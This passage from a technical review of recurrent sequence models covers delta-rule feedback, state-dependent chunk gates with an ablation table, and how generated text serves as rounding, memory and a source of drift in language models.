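The feedback helped most when a network had to keep track of variables. On a task that required executing short programs with up to five variables, DeltaNet scored 61.4 percent, the Recurrent Delta Net 76.3 and the Delta RNN 85.1. Additive linear attention scored zero, and an LSTM scored highest, at 93.2 percent. Scores varied widely between training runs for DeltaNet (by 20.0 points) and the Recurrent Delta Net (by 17.6), but by only 1.9 points for the Delta RNN.

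The feedback made little difference in evaluating nested lists or in language modelling, where perplexity on WikiText-103 was 35.2 for both DeltaNet and the Recurrent Delta Net and 35.0 for the Delta RNN. After the longest training, the Recurrent Delta Net clearly beat an LSTM in nine of 20 Atari games and lost in six.

Irie and colleagues measured performance rather than recovery from disturbances, so the gain on programs could reflect better error correction or a more flexible update. The feedback also forces the layer to process tokens one after another. In their implementation, DeltaNet trained at 63,000 words per second, the Delta RNN at 41,000, and the Recurrent Delta Net at 35,000.

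### Gates that read the state

A less frequent check of the state preserves most of the parallel computation. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SDG*, let a layer process 64 tokens as usual, then compare its state with the one before the chunk. From the change, trained weights compute a score z for every entry of the state matrix, and the entry's gate is

exp(−(z + √(z² + 0.0001²)))

The gate is 0.9999 at a score of 0, 0.82 at a score of 0.1, and within a ten-millionth of 1 at a score of −0.1. The gated state then passes to the next chunk.

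This gate depends on the state, but it does not create a new line of resting states. If a chunk leaves the state unchanged, all scores are zero and every entry shrinks by the same factor, 0.9999. The layer then decays at a fixed rate, with a time constant of 640,000 tokens, and its only resting state is zero. Since no gate can exceed 1, the mechanism can remove unwanted contents but cannot by itself restore a faded value.

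Adding these gates to four models with 1.3 billion parameters lowered perplexity by 0.10 to 0.58 and raised average accuracy on realistic retrieval tasks by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. Deng and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from reading the state. In one version of Gated DeltaNet, they computed the gate from what the chunk would have written to an empty memory, so the gate could not respond to what the layer had already stored.

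| Gate at the end of each chunk | Common sense | Hidden passages, 4,000 tokens | Realistic retrieval | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.73 | 49.60 | 31.28 | 10.37 |
| Learned but constant | 50.76 | 48.73 | 29.32 | 10.03 |
| Computed from the chunk alone | 51.15 | 55.00 | 31.89 | 11.13 |
| Computed from the change in state | 51.20 | 55.67 | 31.91 | 10.95 |

The chunk alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, so most of it must come from giving each entry a separate, input-dependent gate. Reading the state raised scores by at most 0.67 points and lowered the score on long documents by 0.18. These differences are small enough to be chance. Training ran at 85 to 89 percent of the original speed in three of the models and at about 74 percent in Mamba-3. These benchmarks do not require a model to hold exact states over long sequences, which is where state dependence made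 the greatest difference in the experiments of Chung and colleagues.

### Feedback through generated text

Generating text already gives a language model nonlinear feedback, and choosing a token rounds the state. If a head stores parity as 1 or −1 and the model writes "odd" or "even" from time to time, a state of 0.9 leads to the same word as a state of 1. The model can then continue from the word, so the error of 0.1 no longer matters. But an error large enough to produce the wrong word becomes part of the text.

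*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) also describes written reasoning as extra computing steps and a lasting, discrete state. It adds that the text may be wrong and later steps may ignore it. Some models feed back a mixture of possible tokens, so their output is not rounded to a single token at each step. *CoTS* (2026) notes that this feedback can drift and become unstable, and uses discrete tokens to anchor it.

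Written notes help only if the model can retrieve them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that proofs of the power of written reasoning rely on recall, where fixed-size states are weak, and gives this as a reason for adding attention layers. Keeping the entire text avoids this limit for a while, but *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) observes that a text that outgrows the available memory has to be shortened, which again means choosing what to discard. Models can also keep information in external tools, and *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that using them lets state-space models handle longer problems than those they trained on.

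Generation also introduces its own error, which Feng and Meng (2026) analyse mathematically in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*. They consider a source whose hidden state changes at random, such as an alarm that sounds often in one operating condition and rarely in another. A model that only observes the alarm can round its estimate of the hidden condition after every step. Old rounding errors fade as new observations arrive, so an accuracy of ε requires on the order of log(1/ε) bits of memory, however far ahead the model predicts.

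A model that generates the alarms itself has no outside observations to correct it. If its visible output determines its state, the small errors in its predicted probabilities add up over T tokens, and the memory it needs rises to the order of log(T/ε) bits. Making the text a thousand times longer adds about ten bits, which is little for a state with thousands of entries. If the permitted error is set per token, as in perplexity, the memory needed no longer depends on length, so a model can have good perplexity and still drift far from its source over a long generation.
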